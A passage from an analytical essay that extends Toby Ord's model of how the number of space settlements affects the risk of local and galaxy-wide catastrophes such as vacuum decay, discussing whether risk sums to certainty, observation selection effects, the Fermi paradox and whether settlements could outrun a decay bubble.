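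These precedents support the general shape of Ord's curve, but not his numbers. Nobody can test civilisations the way a manufacturer tests thousands of diodes and counts how many fail short. An error in g would affect the safest number of settlements much less than it would affect the risk to a large civilisation. If the true value were a million times smaller than Ord's figure, the safest number would rise only from six to 12, but the risk to a civilisation of 100,000 settlements would fall from 9.5 per cent to about one in ten million.

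### The safest size is not the most valuable

A civilisation with six settlements might be very safe, but it would leave most of the galaxy empty. We can include this loss in Ord's model with only one more assumption, that each settlement adds the same value in every century it exists. A civilisation's value is then its total number of settlement-centuries before catastrophe.

A civilisation with total risk q^N + N × g per century lasts about 1/(q^N + N × g) centuries on average. Multiplying this by N gives the expected number of settlement-centuries. On Ord's figures, this is ten for one settlement, 200 for two, about 857,000 for six and about 999,000 for eight. For larger civilisations, including one that fills the galaxy, it approaches one million but never exceeds it.

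The limit is 1/g because, once galaxy-wide catastrophes are almost the only danger, a civilisation of N settlements lasts about 1/(N × g) centuries, which gives N/(N × g), or 1/g, settlement-centuries. Doubling the number of settlements doubles the value of each century but halves the expected number of centuries, so the total stays the same. Similarly, someone rolling a die until it shows a six needs six rolls on average, whether they roll once a minute or once a second.

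In a familiar calculation, a civilisation that produces value v per century and faces a constant small risk r has an expected future value of about v/r. Thorstad extended a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to study how the level of risk affects the value of reducing it. The 1/g result comes from the v/r calculation when both v and r grow in proportion to the number of settlements.

Ord remarked that, in the worst case, settling other star systems might add no expected value, because the extra risk would outweigh the benefits. The extended model partly supports this. If a lone planet's local risk has already fallen far below g, its expected total is about 1/g settlement-centuries even without expansion, so expansion adds almost nothing. If q is 10 per cent, the first few settlements are extremely valuable, and only later ones add almost nothing. Expansion does not reduce the expected total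 in either case.

Expansion would reduce a civilisation's expected total value if additional settlements were worth less than the first ones. Suppose the value of a century grows with the square root of the number of settlements, perhaps because the thousandth world adds little that is new to art or science. A civilisation with 10,000 settlements would then produce ten times as much value per century as one with 100, but last a hundredth as long, so its expected total value would be a tenth as large.

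### What if time is limited?

The 1/g result assumes that a small civilisation has as long as it needs to accumulate as many settlement-centuries as a large one. A hundred settlements take 10,000 times as long as a million settlements to accumulate the same number. If something else, such as the death of its stars, will end the civilisation after T centuries, the smaller civilisation may run out of time.

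The chance that no galaxy-wide catastrophe has happened after t centuries is about e^(−Ngt). Adding up the N settlements over all T centuries, and weighting each century by the chance that the civilisation is still there, gives the expected number of settlement-centuries:

(1 − e^(−NgT))/g.

If N × g × T is much smaller than one, this is close to N × T, the largest total possible, and doubling the number of settlements nearly doubles the total. If N × g × T is much larger than one, the total is close to 1/g, and further growth adds almost nothing. Growth therefore increases the total substantially until N approaches 1/(g × T).

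Consider a galaxy with 10^11 settlements and a deadline of 10^7 centuries, or a billion years. The largest possible total is 10^18 settlement-centuries.

| Chance per settlement per century (g) | Expected settlement-centuries | Share of the largest possible total | Gain from doubling the number of settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-20 | 9.95 × 10^17 | 99.5 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 10^-19 | 9.5 × 10^17 | 95 per cent | 90 per cent |
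| 10^-18 | 6.3 × 10^17 | 63 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 10^-17 | 1.0 × 10^17 | 10 per cent | Less than 0.01 per cent |
| 10^-13 | 10^13 | 0.001 per cent | Practically zero |

At this size, growth keeps its full benefit only if g is well below 10^-18, or one in a billion billion. The last row of the table sets g at one in ten trillion, a level Ord already doubted a civilisation could reach. With that g and the same deadline, growth would stop helping at around a million settlements, or one for every 100,000 in the full galaxy.

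A longer deadline makes the requirement stricter, because there is more future to lose. If the galaxy's settlements could last until its last stars burn out, roughly 100 trillion years from now, g would have to be well below 10^-23 for full growth to be worthwhile.

These calculations treat a catastrophe as destroying every settlement at once. With g at 10^-13, a full galaxy would last 10,000 years on average before somebody started a catastrophe, but even a disaster moving at the speed of light could take up to 100,000 years to reach the most distant settlements. The total in the table's last row is therefore too low.

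### Can survivors restore everything within a century?

Redundancy works only if repairs are quick. *Reliability Considerations for the Operation of Large Accelerator User Facilities* (2016) gives the example of two interchangeable components that each fail once every 480 hours on average. If staff check them every day and repair any failure immediately, the chance that both fail on the same day is one in 400, so the pair lasts 9,600 hours on average. By the same calculation, checking only every two days would halve the pair's average lifetime.

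Ord's model allows a century for repairs. In that time, even fast ships could reach only the nearest few stars, and rebuilding could begin only after they arrived. In the hardest case, five of the six settlements fail and the remaining one has to rebuild them all before the century ends.

If restoration took five centuries, and we treated each five centuries as a single period, the safest number would rise from six to 14, and the lowest risk from seven in a million per century to about 15 in a million. If restoration took ten centuries, the safest number would be 25 and the lowest risk about 27 in a million. Ord's assumption therefore makes both the safest number and the lowest risk too low.

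Slow restoration affects the value of a large civilisation much less, as long as the civilisation replaces settlements faster than it loses them. A ruined world produces no value while it is empty, but nobody there can start a galaxy-wide catastrophe either, so the expected total value is still about 1/g if there is no deadline. Ord's model can't represent a civilisation that slowly dies out by losing settlements faster than it replaces them, because in that model a single surviving settlement is always enough to restore the rest.

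Assuming that settlements fail independently also makes the safest number smaller. If half of them always survived or failed together, the safest number would rise to about ten, with a risk of about 11 in a million. A danger that threatened all settlements equally and didn't depend on their number, such as a collision with another universe, would increase the risk at every size by the same amount and leave the safest number unchanged.

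### What if settlements differ or conditions change?

In reality, some settlements would be more fragile than others. For a given average q, these differences reduce the risk of losing them all. Two settlements that each have a 10 per cent chance of failing have a 1 per cent chance of both failing. If one has a 1 per cent chance and the other 19 per cent, the average is the same, but the chance that both fail is only 0.19 per cent. With equal numbers of strong and weak settlements like these, the safest number would be five. Ord's assumption that all settlements are equally fragile therefore makes the safest number slightly too high.

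Differences in g have little effect on the total risk if the average stays the same and every individual chance is small. But a young civilisation could underestimate the risk of expanding because of them. Suppose one settlement in a thousand has a one in 1,000 chance per century of starting a galaxy-wide catastrophe, and the others have none. The average is still one in a million. A civilisation with six settlements would probably have no dangerous ones and might conclude that expansion was harmless. With a million settlements, it would have about a thousand dangerous ones and a 63 per cent risk of catastrophe per century.

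The rates could also change over time. Better protection against asteroids and disease would reduce q, and a fall from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would cut the safest number of settlements from six to three. A discovery that made galaxy-wide catastrophes easier to cause would also reduce the safest number, but only by about one for each tenfold rise in g. A civilisation with a million settlements could hardly shrink back to six, so the possibility of such a discovery is a reason to be more cautious about growth than today's g would suggest. If g fell quickly enough over the centuries, however, the 1/g limit would no longer apply.

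### Does the danger from each settlement depend on how many there are?

The assumption that g is constant matters more than any other to whether growth adds value. Ord treats each settlement as equally dangerous however many others there are. Stone noted in the June 2025 essay that a larger civilisation has more energy for both weapons and defences, which could raise or lower g.

Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation of Sagan's argument about guards shows how the danger per member could rise. In the simulation, managers respond to a security gap by hiring more guards, but they can supervise only a fixed number. Each guard therefore becomes more likely to be an infiltrator as the force grows. Security improves for a while and then declines before it reaches the desired level, so the managers hire still more guards until they reach the limit of their budget. Ghaffarzadegan had no field data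 to test this against, so the simulation shows only that such a reversal is possible. Settlements could face a similar problem if the institutions that inspect dangerous experiments grew more slowly than the civilisation.

Having more settlements could also make each one safer, for example if neighbours watched one another or shared lessons from near misses. The table compares three possibilities, each starting with g at one in a million for a single settlement.

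| How g changes with N | Safest number of settlements | Effect of doubling a large civilisation on its expected settlement-centuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to N | 5 | Halves them |
| Stays constant | 6 | Practically none |
| Falls in proportion to the square root of N | 7 | Increases them by 41 per cent |

Whether g rises or falls with N has little effect on the safest number of settlements, but it determines whether further growth raises or lowers the expected value of the future. If g rises with N, expansion beyond a handful of settlements lowers that value, as Ord feared. If g falls with N, a larger civilisation is more valuable even though its total risk may be higher. Total risk would stop rising only if doubling the number of settlements at least halved the risk from each one.

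The amount of energy needed to start a catastrophe could also make g change abruptly. Stone pointed out in the February 2026 sequel that the best number of independent civilisations depends partly on this amount. If triggering vacuum decay took the combined output of 100 stars, a civilisation with 99 settlements, each using one star, couldn't do it even if all the settlements cooperated. If vacuum decay were the only galaxy-wide danger, each of the 99 settlements would make the civilisation safer, and the risk of growing larger would depend on whether anyone could gain control of 100 stars.

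Stone accepts Ord's conclusion that there is a safest number of colonies, but gives no figure. Stone thinks the civilisation would need enough independent colonies to survive local disasters and failures of shared infrastructure, but few enough for somebody to coordinate or monitor them. The number would depend on how strongly space favours defence, how quickly isolated colonies' values drift apart and which galaxy-wide dangers are real, so Stone expects people would have to keep revising it as they learned more.

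In Ord's model, N is both the number of places that can fail separately and the number of governments that can start a galaxy-wide catastrophe, but these numbers could differ. If one government controlled every dangerous experiment on 20 self-sufficient planets, and the planets still failed independently, the civilisation would have the redundancy of 20 settlements but only one government that could start a catastrophe. With Ord's figures, its total risk would be about one in a million per century, compared with seven in a million for six independent settlements.

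## Does a tiny chance per settlement make catastrophe certain in the end?

On Ord's figures, a civilisation with more than six settlements becomes riskier with each one it adds. Stone goes further in the June 2025 essay, arguing that however small the chance that a star system starts a galaxy-wide catastrophe, enough systems and enough time will bring the total chance to effectively 100 per cent. Motives hardly matter on this view, because even a very unlikely act becomes likely given enough opportunities. Stone assumes that such catastrophes are physically possible, and that no superintelligence has travelled with the settlers to prevent them.

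A tiny chance per settlement does make catastrophe certain in the end if that chance per century, g, and the number of settlements, N, never change. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for T centuries is then (1 − g)^(N × T), which shrinks towards zero as T grows. But it may shrink too slowly to matter. A single settlement with a one in ten trillion chance per century would have only about a 10 per cent chance of starting a catastrophe in the next 100 trillion years, by which time the last stars will have burned out. With 100 billion such settlements, the chance would pass 99 per cent within about 46,000 years.

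In a comment on Stone's essay, Joseph Chu pointed out that usable energy will eventually run out anyway, so no civilisation can last forever. A catastrophe that becomes likely only after the energy runs out threatens nobody.

### When do the chances add up to certainty?

The chances may also change over time. As before, N(t) is the number of settlements in century t. Let g(t) be the chance that each of them starts a galaxy-wide catastrophe in that century. The chance that nobody ever starts one is

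(1 − g(1))^N(1) × (1 − g(2))^N(2) × (1 − g(3))^N(3) × …

Sandberg and Armstrong used a similar product for local catastrophes, and the same test applies here. It depends on S, the sum of N(t) × g(t) over all centuries. If S grows without limit, a catastrophe is certain in the end. If S is finite, and no single century is certain to bring a catastrophe, the civilisation has some chance of avoiding one for ever. When the risk in each century is small, that chance is about e^(−S), or 90 per cent if S is 0.1, 37 per cent if S is 1 and one in 22,000 if S is 10.

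Stone's conclusion therefore holds only if the chances for all the centuries add up to an infinite total, which a chance above zero in every century doesn't guarantee. The table shows four possibilities for a civilisation that always has 1,000 settlements, each with a g of one in a million in the first century.

| How g changes | S | Chance that a catastrophe ever starts |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | Infinite | Certain |
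| Falls as 1/t | Infinite | Certain, but below one half for more than 10^300 centuries |
| Falls by 1 per cent each century | 0.1 | 9.5 per cent |
| Falls as 1/t² | 0.0016 | 0.16 per cent |

In the second row, local and galaxy-wide risks behave very differently. If the risk of a local catastrophe falls as 1/t, a lone settlement is certain to fail eventually, but Sandberg and Armstrong found that adding one copy gives some chance of lasting for ever. Both settlements would have to fail in the same century, and the chance of that falls as 1/t². For galaxy-wide catastrophes, a second settlement doubles every term in the sum.

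### How fast must g fall if the civilisation is growing?

A growing civilisation must reduce g faster, because N(t) × g(t) must still have a finite sum. The speed of light prevents N(t) from growing faster than t³ for long. If N(t) grows as t³, g must fall faster than 1/t⁴ for N(t) × g(t) to fall faster than 1/t. Every settlement must then become more than 10,000 times safer each time the civilisation becomes ten times older.

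| Growth in the number of settlements | How fast g must fall to make S finite |
|---|---|
| None | Faster than 1/t |
| With the logarithm of t | Slightly faster than 1/t (1/t^1.1 is enough) |
| As t², across the disc of a galaxy | Faster than 1/t³ |
| As t³, at a steady speed in all directions | Faster than 1/t⁴ |
| Doubling every century | By more than half each century |

The condition for t³ growth applies only while that growth lasts. If settlers fill a galaxy and go no further, g then needs to fall only slightly faster than 1/t. The same is true for settlers who travel between galaxies, once the expansion of the universe has ended their growth.

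The logarithmic growth in the second row is also enough to protect against local catastrophes. On the schedule described earlier, it gave a civilisation about a 66 per cent chance of surviving them for ever. If g started at one in a million and fell as 1/t², galaxy-wide catastrophes would add only about two in a million to the total risk. It is therefore mathematically possible to survive both dangers indefinitely, at least for a civilisation that grows extremely slowly.

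Ord stated a stricter requirement in his reply to Stone. He wrote that to survive indefinitely, humanity must reduce its risk per century by some constant fraction each century, and that this might have to be a deliberate and permanent priority. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and falls by a tenth each century, the chance of surviving for ever is about 90 per cent. If it falls by a hundredth each century, the chance is about 37 per cent. A constant fraction is sufficient but not necessary, because the sum of the risks can be finite even if the fraction shrinks. For example, a risk that falls as 1/t² has a finite sum, although it drops by 2 per cent between the 100th century and the 101st and by only 0.2 per cent between the 1,000th and the 1,001st.

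If g falls by a constant fraction each century, its decline will eventually outpace even t³ growth in the number of settlements, but the total risk can be very large before then. Suppose g falls by 1 per cent a century. A single settlement's chances of causing a catastrophe then add up to 100 times the initial g. For a civilisation with t³ settlements, which has 1,000 in its tenth century and a million in its hundredth, the sum is about 590 million times the initial g. To keep the total risk for all time near 1 per cent, g would have to start at about one in 59 billion.

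Whether g could fall like this depends partly on whether people can learn from smaller disasters. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* disputes the claim that nuclear war must eventually happen if there is any chance of it each year. A purely accidental war might be like a coin toss, but most wars depend on choices that people can change, and a limited accidental conflict might prompt them to make a larger one less likely. The argument works less well for vacuum decay, because there is no limited version to learn from.

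It may also be impossible to reduce g below some minimum. Sandberg and Armstrong say that any finite safety technology will fail to prevent some random events. Any minimum above zero would make S infinite if the civilisation had infinite time. If its time is limited, the minimum matters only if it is large enough to add up to a significant total in that time.

### What if the catastrophe is impossible?

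The calculations so far treat the settlements' chances as independent, even when nobody knows whether the catastrophe can happen at all. Michael St. Jules, another reader, suspected that Stone was treating events as more independent than they are. He referred to an example from his comment on a post about nuclear war, in which a player tosses one of two coins and loses if it lands on tails. One coin is fair and the other has heads on both sides. The player doesn't know which coin it is, but thinks it is probably the two-headed one.

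Suppose the player is 90 per cent sure that the coin has two heads. The chance of tails on the first toss is 5 per cent, half of the 10 per cent chance that the coin is fair. The chance of ever losing can't exceed 10 per cent, because a coin with two heads never lands on tails. Treating every toss as a separate 5 per cent risk would wrongly give a 99.4 per cent chance of losing within 100 tosses. After ten heads in a row, the chance that the coin is fair has fallen to about one in 9,000.

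David Johnston's post *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, which St. Jules was commenting on, describes a similar mistake in forecasting. Suppose an expert gives a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war in the next year. If every year has the same independent chance, the chance of war within a century is 99.4 per cent. But the expert is uncertain about the true rate, and should lower the estimate if decades pass peacefully. In a model that allows for this, Johnston finds that the chance of war falls to 83 per cent. With more realistic inputs, it is 76 per cent if the years are independent and 57 per cent if the model allows for uncertainty about the rate.

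A simple version of such a model starts with a one in 20 chance of war in the first year. Each peaceful year adds one to the 20, so after 40 peaceful years the chance is one in 60. The chance of a century without war is then 19/20 × 20/21 × 21/22 × … × 118/119, which cancels to 19/119, or 16 per cent, close to Johnston's figure.

Learning delays certainty in this model but doesn't prevent it. The chance of peace takes about 1,900 years to fall to 1 per cent, compared with 90 years if the years are independent. It continues to fall towards zero because the model allows the rate of war to be very low but assigns no probability to its being exactly zero. St. Jules's coin, by contrast, has a real chance of never landing on tails, so the chance of losing stops rising at 10 per cent.

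The laws of physics may make some galaxy-wide catastrophes impossible in the same way. *Destroying the universe* gives a 25 per cent chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger vacuum decay. Suppose that, if it is possible, each settlement has a one in ten billion chance of triggering it per century. Averaged over both cases, the chance is one in 40 billion per settlement per century. The table compares the results of wrongly treating this average as an independent chance for each settlement with the results of treating vacuum decay as possible for all settlements or for none.

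| Settlement-centuries | Treated as separate chances | Possible for all or for none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.5 per cent | 2.4 per cent |
| 10 billion | 22 per cent | 16 per cent |
| 100 billion | 92 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 1 trillion | Practically certain | 25 per cent |

The two methods give nearly the same answer for a small civilisation, which may be why the mistake is easy to miss. For a full galaxy, one method puts the chance of catastrophe near 100 per cent and the other puts it at 25 per cent. The physicists in the *Vacuum Decay* survey mostly gave answers near zero or near 100 per cent when asked whether technology could trigger decay, so their average is also a poor guide to each settlement's separate risk.

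The overall chance of a galaxy-wide catastrophe can't exceed the chance that at least one such catastrophe is possible, including those that nobody has thought of. On Stone's later estimate, that limit is between 20 and 70 per cent, however many settlements there are. This is consistent with the June 2025 essay, which assumed that the dangers were real, but it rules out "effectively 100 per cent" as an overall forecast.

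It also shows why the "probably" in that essay's title was ambiguous. Dan Keys, a reader, pointed out that the title might mean either that more than half of civilisations that grow very large destroy themselves, or that there is probably some fact about the universe that makes nearly all of them do so. He accepted the first claim and rejected the second.

A reader of Johnston's post raised a different objection to extending forecasts over long periods, which is that some risks come with a particular change and then pass. The reader noted that most of Ord's one in six estimate for existential catastrophe this century comes from artificial intelligence, a risk of this kind, so forecasts should not use the same figure for every later century. Settlements might face a similar temporary risk when they first learn to manipulate the vacuum. If each of 100 billion settlements had a one in ten trillion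 chance of disaster at that moment and none afterwards, the total risk would be 1 per cent for all time, instead of 1 per cent per century.

### Differences and similarities between settlements

Differences in g between settlements hardly change the total risk if the average stays the same, but uncertainty about a fact that all settlements share can change it substantially. Consider 1,000 settlements with an average g of one in 1,000. The risk of a catastrophe in a century is 63.2 per cent whether every settlement has that chance or half have no chance and half have a chance of two in 1,000. But if there is an even chance that all 1,000 are harmless and an even chance that they all have a chance of two in 1,000, the risk is only 43.2 per cent. Learning that the danger may be physically impossible therefore weakens Stone's argument far more than learning that some governments are more careful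 than others.

Settlements that behave alike, as copies of one program would, also provide fewer independent chances for a catastrophe to start. Stone notes in the sequel that, in the extreme case, the chance of a galaxy-wide catastrophe would be very close to either zero or one. In a comment on the first essay, OscarD noted that the claim of inevitability depends on the systems being roughly independent, and suggested that safety might require some conformity.

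The disadvantage is that similar settlements are more likely to be destroyed together. Suppose 600 settlements form six groups, and the settlements in each group always act alike and meet the same fate. On Ord's figures, the total risk would be 7 in a million per century, the same as for six independent settlements, compared with 600 in a million for 600 independent settlements. If all 600 belonged to one group, the galaxy-wide risk would fall to one in a million, but the total risk would be 10 per cent because anything that destroyed one settlement would destroy them all.

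That example exaggerates the disadvantage, because similar settlements would still be hit by different asteroids. They would be destroyed together only by dangers that exploited something they shared. Stone's example is a virus in common infrastructure.

Suppose identical behaviour reduces the galaxy-wide risk from N × g to g, but adds a chance s per century that a shared flaw destroys every settlement. This makes the civilisation safer only if s is less than (N − 1) × g. For 100 settlements with a g of one in a million, s would have to be below 99 in a million. For 100 billion settlements with a g of one in ten trillion, s would only have to be below about 1 per cent. A large civilisation therefore gains much more from similarity than a small one, although a 1 per cent chance of losing everything each century would still be terrible.

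### What evidence could show that g is small enough?

Nobody has seen a galaxy-wide catastrophe, so we can use experience to put an upper limit on g only by counting the times one could have started and didn't. If there have been no catastrophes in T independent trials, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the chance per trial is below about 3/T, because if it were higher, the probability of seeing none would be less than 5 per cent.

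This rule gives weak limits even for familiar dangers. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If we treat the 81 years since then as independent trials, the rule puts the chance per year below about 3.7 per cent. A yearly chance just under that limit would still mean about a 98 per cent chance of nuclear war within a century.

Showing that g is below one in ten trillion would take 30 trillion settlement-centuries without a catastrophe. Six settlements would need 500 trillion years, several times longer than the stars will burn. A civilisation with 100 billion settlements would need only 30,000 years, but if g were one in ten trillion, it would have a 95 per cent chance of destroying itself in that time. The same is true for any value of g, because a record without catastrophes is strong evidence against a given level of risk only if a catastrophe would have been likely at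 that level.

Physicists can sometimes count natural events as extra trials. Before a collider at the Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York began work, they considered whether it might produce strangelets, the droplets of strange matter described earlier. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* explains why the Moon's survival was less reassuring than it seemed. If the collider had been almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays should have produced at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. But on the most cautious assumptions, if the collider had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the Moon would still have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving.

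If counting trials can't establish a small enough figure, a theory might. A calculation could show that triggering vacuum decay is impossible, or so difficult that g is below one in 10^20. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, warn that such a figure is only the chance of a catastrophe if the argument for it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full chance is

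P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report calculates a one in a billion chance of catastrophe. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument has a flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does, the overall chance is just over one in a million. Nearly all of that chance comes from the possible flaw, so making the calculated figure smaller would hardly reduce it.

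A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospitals get drug doses wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases, even though lives depend on them. An argument can fail because its theory is inadequate, its model applies the theory badly or its calculation contains an error. If the theory, model and calculation were each 99.9 per cent reliable, the argument would still have about a 0.3 per cent chance of failing. A second argument helps if it is independent, since two independent arguments that each had a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw would both be flawed only once in a million cases. But two arguments about vacuum decay would probably rely on much of the same physics.

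Despite this, Ord's target of one in ten trillion per settlement may still be achievable, because of the distinction he drew in his reply to Stone between the objective chance and anyone's confidence in it. Suppose a calculation gives a g of one in 10^20, but has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, in which case g is one in a billion. The average is about one in a trillion. Multiplying that by 100 billion settlements would give a 10 per cent risk in every century, but a flaw would affect all the settlements together. If the calculation is right, they are practically safe, and if it is wrong, they are practically certain to be destroyed within a few centuries. The overall risk is therefore about 0.1 per cent, even over thousands of centuries.

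A civilisation willing to accept a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe over its whole history therefore needs a little more than 99 per cent confidence that its settlements are safe enough. Scientists often reach that level of confidence. It is harder to make the objective chance of catastrophe low enough, particularly when it depends on how billions of governments behave as well as on physics.

### Why survivors can't simply count the centuries

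The 3/T rule is also misleading when the event would kill everybody who might record it. Suppose a million separate civilisations each have a 50 per cent chance of ending in any century. After ten centuries, about 1,000 are left. Only these survivors can apply the rule, and since none of them has recorded a catastrophe, they would all conclude that their risk is probably below about 30 per cent per century, when it is actually 50 per cent.

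Tegmark and Bostrom made this point about the Earth in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005). Life has survived here for nearly four billion years, but observers can only find that their own species has survived so far. Even if vacuum decay typically sterilised each region of the universe every 10,000 years, the few remaining observers would look back on an unbroken history. This is an observation selection effect. It doesn't apply to St. Jules's player, who would still be there to see the coin land tails.

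Survival may still provide some evidence, depending on how late the survivors make their observations. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) considers a universe that decays within a few tens of billions of years. Observations at a finite time could never absolutely rule out such a universe, but late enough observations would be strong statistical evidence against it, since very little of it would last that long.

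Tegmark and Bostrom found two ways around the selection effect. One was to look at planets and stars whose destruction would not have killed us. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter in the past 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see many stars more than ten billion years old. If such disasters were common, some of these planets and stars should be gone. This method fails for vacuum decay, because nobody could see a bubble of decayed vacuum before it arrived.

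For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Earlier research had estimated how many habitable planets formed at each time. If bubbles destroyed regions of space at a constant rate, a region's chance of lasting until time t would fall as e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time between disasters. Multiplying the number of planets formed at each time by this chance shows when observers should expect their planets to have formed. If τ were short, almost all observers would live on planets that formed much earlier than the Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years.

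That is a natural risk of less than about one in ten million per century. They then argued that nature produces the relevant collisions at least 1,000 times as often as particle accelerators do, which limits the risk from accelerators to at most one in a trillion per year. They called this reassuringly small, and for one planet it may be. But it amounts to one in ten billion per century, and if 100 billion settlements each ran that risk, there would be about ten catastrophes per century on average. The true risk could be far lower, but the limit would have to be 1,000 times lower to show that the risk meets Ord's target.

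Adrian Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, objected that we can't infer how likely most catastrophes are from the Earth's age. If planets are destroyed at a constant rate, those that formed early and those that formed late have the same chance of lasting the few billion years that observers need to evolve. Disasters would make late planets rarer only if they also stopped planets from forming. Asteroids don't do this, and a stray black hole would probably have moved on before a later planet formed. The objection is convincing for those dangers but much weaker for vacuum decay, because a bubble that passed through this part of space before the Earth formed would have prevented it from forming.

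Kent also disputed the limit for accelerators. He argued that, on sufficiently cautious assumptions, natural collisions might be only ten times as dangerous as those in accelerators, which would make the limit 100 times weaker. He also thought it highly contentious to call even an annual risk of one in a trillion reassuring when the possible loss includes all future generations.

Neither method covers catastrophes that only technology can cause, as Tegmark and Bostrom acknowledged. According to *Destroying the universe*, the most energetic cosmic ray ever detected could produce a collision with about 50 times the energy of those at the Large Hadron Collider. This is good evidence that the next few generations of accelerators will be safe, but we can infer almost nothing from it about a machine that brought a thousand Higgs bosons together. The heat of the early universe is also weaker evidence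 than it sounds. Physicists generally assume that the temperature was once enormous, but they have direct evidence only for temperatures up to a few thousandths of a GeV, more than a trillion times below the energy at which the Higgs field may become unstable.

### What does a silent sky show?

If there are other civilisations, they add more chances for a catastrophe. In an exchange with Stone, Chu argued that somebody should have settled the Milky Way or destroyed it by now. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, and the Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce a technical civilisation. That leaves roughly nine billion years in which others could have done the same, and settling a galaxy might take only about 100 million. Chu inferred that either we are alone in the galaxy, the dangers are exaggerated or, most likely, benign aliens are nearby and keep the galaxy safe.

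Stone replied that the selection effect could explain the silence. If aliens had already arisen, they would have started a catastrophe and we would be dead, so we could only exist in a universe where none had arisen. Chu answered that this rules out too much. A catastrophe can't spread faster than light, so our existence excludes only those that started near enough and long enough ago to have reached us. It doesn't rule out distant catastrophes, careful civilisations that Chu called "Gardeners", or aliens who expand slowly.

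Chu is right about what our existence excludes, but has no strong evidence for benign aliens, since an empty galaxy would look the same. Stone is right that silence doesn't show that the dangers are exaggerated, because a sky full of approaching vacuum-decay bubbles would look like a safe one. But a slower catastrophe should be visible from a distance. Tegmark and Bostrom note that a chain reaction of black holes or strange matter, spreading below the speed of light, would create dark spheres that astronomers could see before it reached the Earth. Nobody has found any, which is some evidence that such disasters are rare.

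How rare such catastrophes are per civilisation depends on how many civilisations there have been, which nobody knows. If a million had each filled a galaxy without causing a visible disaster, that would be strong evidence that g was small for the slower catastrophes. If there have been none, the absence of visible disasters is no evidence about g. But a million galaxy-sized civilisations should be visible, so the fact that we see no sign of them is also evidence that few have ever existed, which makes the absence of disasters less reassuring.

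Stone considers the answer to the Fermi paradox one of the most important inputs to any long-term plan. If aliens exist within reach, their settlements also add to S, and humans can't make S finite by reducing their own g.

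## How far could one catastrophe spread?

No catastrophe can spread faster than light, so settlements far from where one starts have some time left. Within the Milky Way, distance would delay vacuum decay but not stop it. A bubble of decayed vacuum that started at one edge of the galaxy would reach the other about 100,000 years later. *Eternity in six hours* estimates that settlers in fairly slow ships would need between 50 million and a billion years to spread across the galaxy's disc, which is 500 to 10,000 times as long as the bubble would take to cross it. A settlement 50,000 light years from where the bubble started would have about 50,000 years before it arrived, roughly ten times as long as people have kept written records.

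Distant settlements could get warning of a catastrophe that spreads slower than light, because news of it travels at the speed of light. Hostile probes moving at a tenth of that speed would take a million years to cross the galaxy, and settlements on the far side could hear about them 900,000 years before they arrived. If the probes moved at 99 per cent of the speed of light, the warning time would shrink to about 1,000 years.

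### Could ships outrun it?

In a comment on Stone's June 2025 essay, Jelle Donders suggested that very fast probes could put part of a civilisation permanently out of danger. Two probes leaving in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light would move apart at nearly twice that speed, so a disaster at one could apparently never reach the other.

Dan Keys replied that speeds don't add up like this. If two ships leave the same place in opposite directions at speeds u and v, the speed of one as measured from the other is

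(u + v)/(1 + uv/c²),

where c is the speed of light. For two ships that each travel at 0.7c, this comes to about 0.94c, not 1.4c. Light from either ship can therefore still catch the other.

The result is the same from the Earth's point of view. After ten years, each ship is seven light years away and the gap between them is 14 light years. If somebody on one ship then triggers vacuum decay, the wall of the bubble expands towards the other ship at the speed of light, gaining 0.3 light years on it every year and reaching it after about 47 years. If the ships travelled at 0.99c, the wall would take nearly 2,000 years by the Earth's clocks to reach the second ship.

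Sen (2015) points out in *Riding Gravity Away from Doomsday* that, in a space that didn't expand, only a ship that accelerated forever could escape the wall of a vacuum decay bubble. If a ship kept accelerating at the strength of Earth's gravity, light that started more than about a light year behind it would never catch it. But the wall would start to gain on the ship as soon as its engines stopped, and no known fuel could power them forever.

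Donders accepted the correction. The survivors would then be a thin shell of settlers moving outwards just ahead of an expanding region of destruction. But Keys had noted that the expansion of the universe changes the calculation.

### The event horizon

Gravity binds the Milky Way to about 50 other galaxies in the Local Group, but the distances between such groups are growing at an increasing rate. According to *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021), these distances will eventually double about every 12 billion years.

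Light can cross only a limited part of a universe that expands like this. On a map of the galaxies as they are today, each centimetre represents a greater distance as space expands, so a flash of light crosses the map more and more slowly. If distances doubled every 12 billion years from now on, the flash would cover about 8.7 billion light years of the map in the first 12 billion years, and half as much in each 12 billion years as in the previous 12 billion. It would never get beyond 17.3 billion light years.

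The actual limit for light leaving today is about 16.5 billion light years, because the expansion hasn't yet settled into regular doubling. *The Expanding Universe* (2025) defines this limit, the event horizon, as the distance light can travel between now and the end of the universe, and notes that most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it. We see them by light that left long ago, but nothing that happens here today can ever affect them.

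Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie within the event horizon, less than 5 per cent of those we can observe in principle. About three of them move out of reach every year. A catastrophe that keeps spreading at a tenth of the speed of light can reach only a tenth as far as light, and so only a thousandth as many galaxies, or about 20 million. Probes would have to stop and reaccelerate to reach even that many, because the expansion of space gradually slows them as they coast.

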